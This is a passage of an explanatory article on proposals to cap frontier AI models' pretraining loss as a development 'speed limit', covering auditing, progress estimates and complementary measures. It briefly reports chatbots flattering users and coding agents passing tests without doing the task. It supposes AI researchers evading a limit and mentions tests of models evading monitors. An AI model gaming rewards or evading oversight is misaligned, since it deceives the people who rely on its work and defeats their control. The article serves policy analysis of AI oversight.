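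An auditor would probably notice a missing letter. Kaplan also worries about less obvious changes, since the way a company trains a model or formats the test can change the measured loss. Larsen and colleagues add that a company might have good reasons to adopt a new tokenizer or train its model to predict several tokens at once. Auditors would then have to decide whether a worse score reflected an honest research choice. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and briefly train the model themselves to see whether its loss falls quickly.

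Most benchmarks have the same weakness when they are used as limits. A developer that wants a low score on a coding test can give the model less time or poor tools. Loss at least doesn't depend on choices like those, so an honest company and its auditor have fewer details to argue about.

### How much a limit would slow progress

A limit on loss would leave companies free to improve everything that comes after pretraining. Ivanov estimated how much progress this would allow. The 19 reasoning models in the study came out between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov fitted their index scores to a formula with two inputs, the base model's loss and the release date:

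index = *a* − *b* × loss + 6.9 × years.

Here *a* and *b* are constants. The last term means that, among models with the same loss, the index rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so progress at a fixed loss was 52% as fast. If the result applied to the leading companies, an improvement that normally takes two years would take almost four under a limit.

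Ivanov presents this as the most a limit could achieve. Companies under a real limit would move people and computing power into reinforcement learning and other later stages, which could make those improve faster. But developers of open models can also train on answers from stronger closed models, an advantage the leaders don't have, so the 52% could be too high for them. The estimate is better evidence that a limit would have some effect than that it would halve the speed of progress.

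Kaplan worries that a limit might lead companies to put smaller pretrained models through heavier reinforcement learning, which could be less safe. Rewards used at this stage have already led chatbots to flatter users and coding agents to pass tests without doing the task. A company that has to get all of its progress from such rewards has more reason to over-optimise for them.

Restrictions could also lead to a sudden jump later, because researchers would keep finding better pretraining algorithms even if their companies couldn't use them fully. If training efficiency doubled each year, a company released from a limit after two years could immediately train with the equivalent of four times as much computation. Rivals might obtain the unused algorithms through leaks or theft. Larsen and colleagues would therefore also restrict research on pretraining algorithms, though that is harder to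 check than a finished model's loss.

They still consider Pachocki's proposal worthwhile. A delay would be harmful only if a later jump outweighed the time gained, and developers could lift the limit gradually. They are less confident that a limit on loss would be enough. Current pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning to turn them into superhuman AI researchers, which could then find ways around the limit, so a durable slowdown would also have to cover training after pretraining.

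### Measuring other parts of development

Kaplan proposes using several measurements. Faisal lists a capability index for finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors would work inside the companies, because some of the most capable models are never released to the public.

These measures avoid much of what Kaplan criticises in loss. The index rises when reinforcement learning makes a model more capable, and a test of evasion measures something closer to the danger developers want to avoid. But a company can calculate the index only after training the model, whereas it can track loss during pretraining and stop before the model reaches its most capable form. Kaplan himself says loss can help forecast a model's strength after pretraining.

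The index also inherits problems from its benchmarks, such as tests on which models already score close to the maximum and scores that depend on how one treats perfect results. It works better alongside loss than as a replacement for it, because a low loss can be an early sign of a strong model before anyone has tested it, and a high index can identify a strong model whose loss is ordinary.

Pachocki's original proposal was closer to Kaplan's position than the argument over a "speed limit" suggests. Pachocki called for limits based on loss "and other measurements", and acknowledged that loss misses advances outside pretraining. Kaplan supports publishing loss and wants a complete system of limits to compensate for the metric's drawbacks. They disagree mainly about how much weight to give loss, and whether a company would respond to a limit by slowing down or by changing its methods.

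Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes related measures of how much AI research and development is done by AI, how well people oversee AI's actions, and how the company divides its computing power. These measures could show a dangerous change in how a laboratory works even when its latest model is no more capable than the previous one. They also need close auditing, because a company can choose what counts as AI doing the research and what counts as a person directing it.

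Some restraints would not require a target score. Faisal reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks in late November. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that companies wait a set number of days before using a new model in their own AI research if it advances the frontier. An auditor could check a waiting period more easily than a small change in loss, but someone would still need a metric to decide which models advance the frontier.
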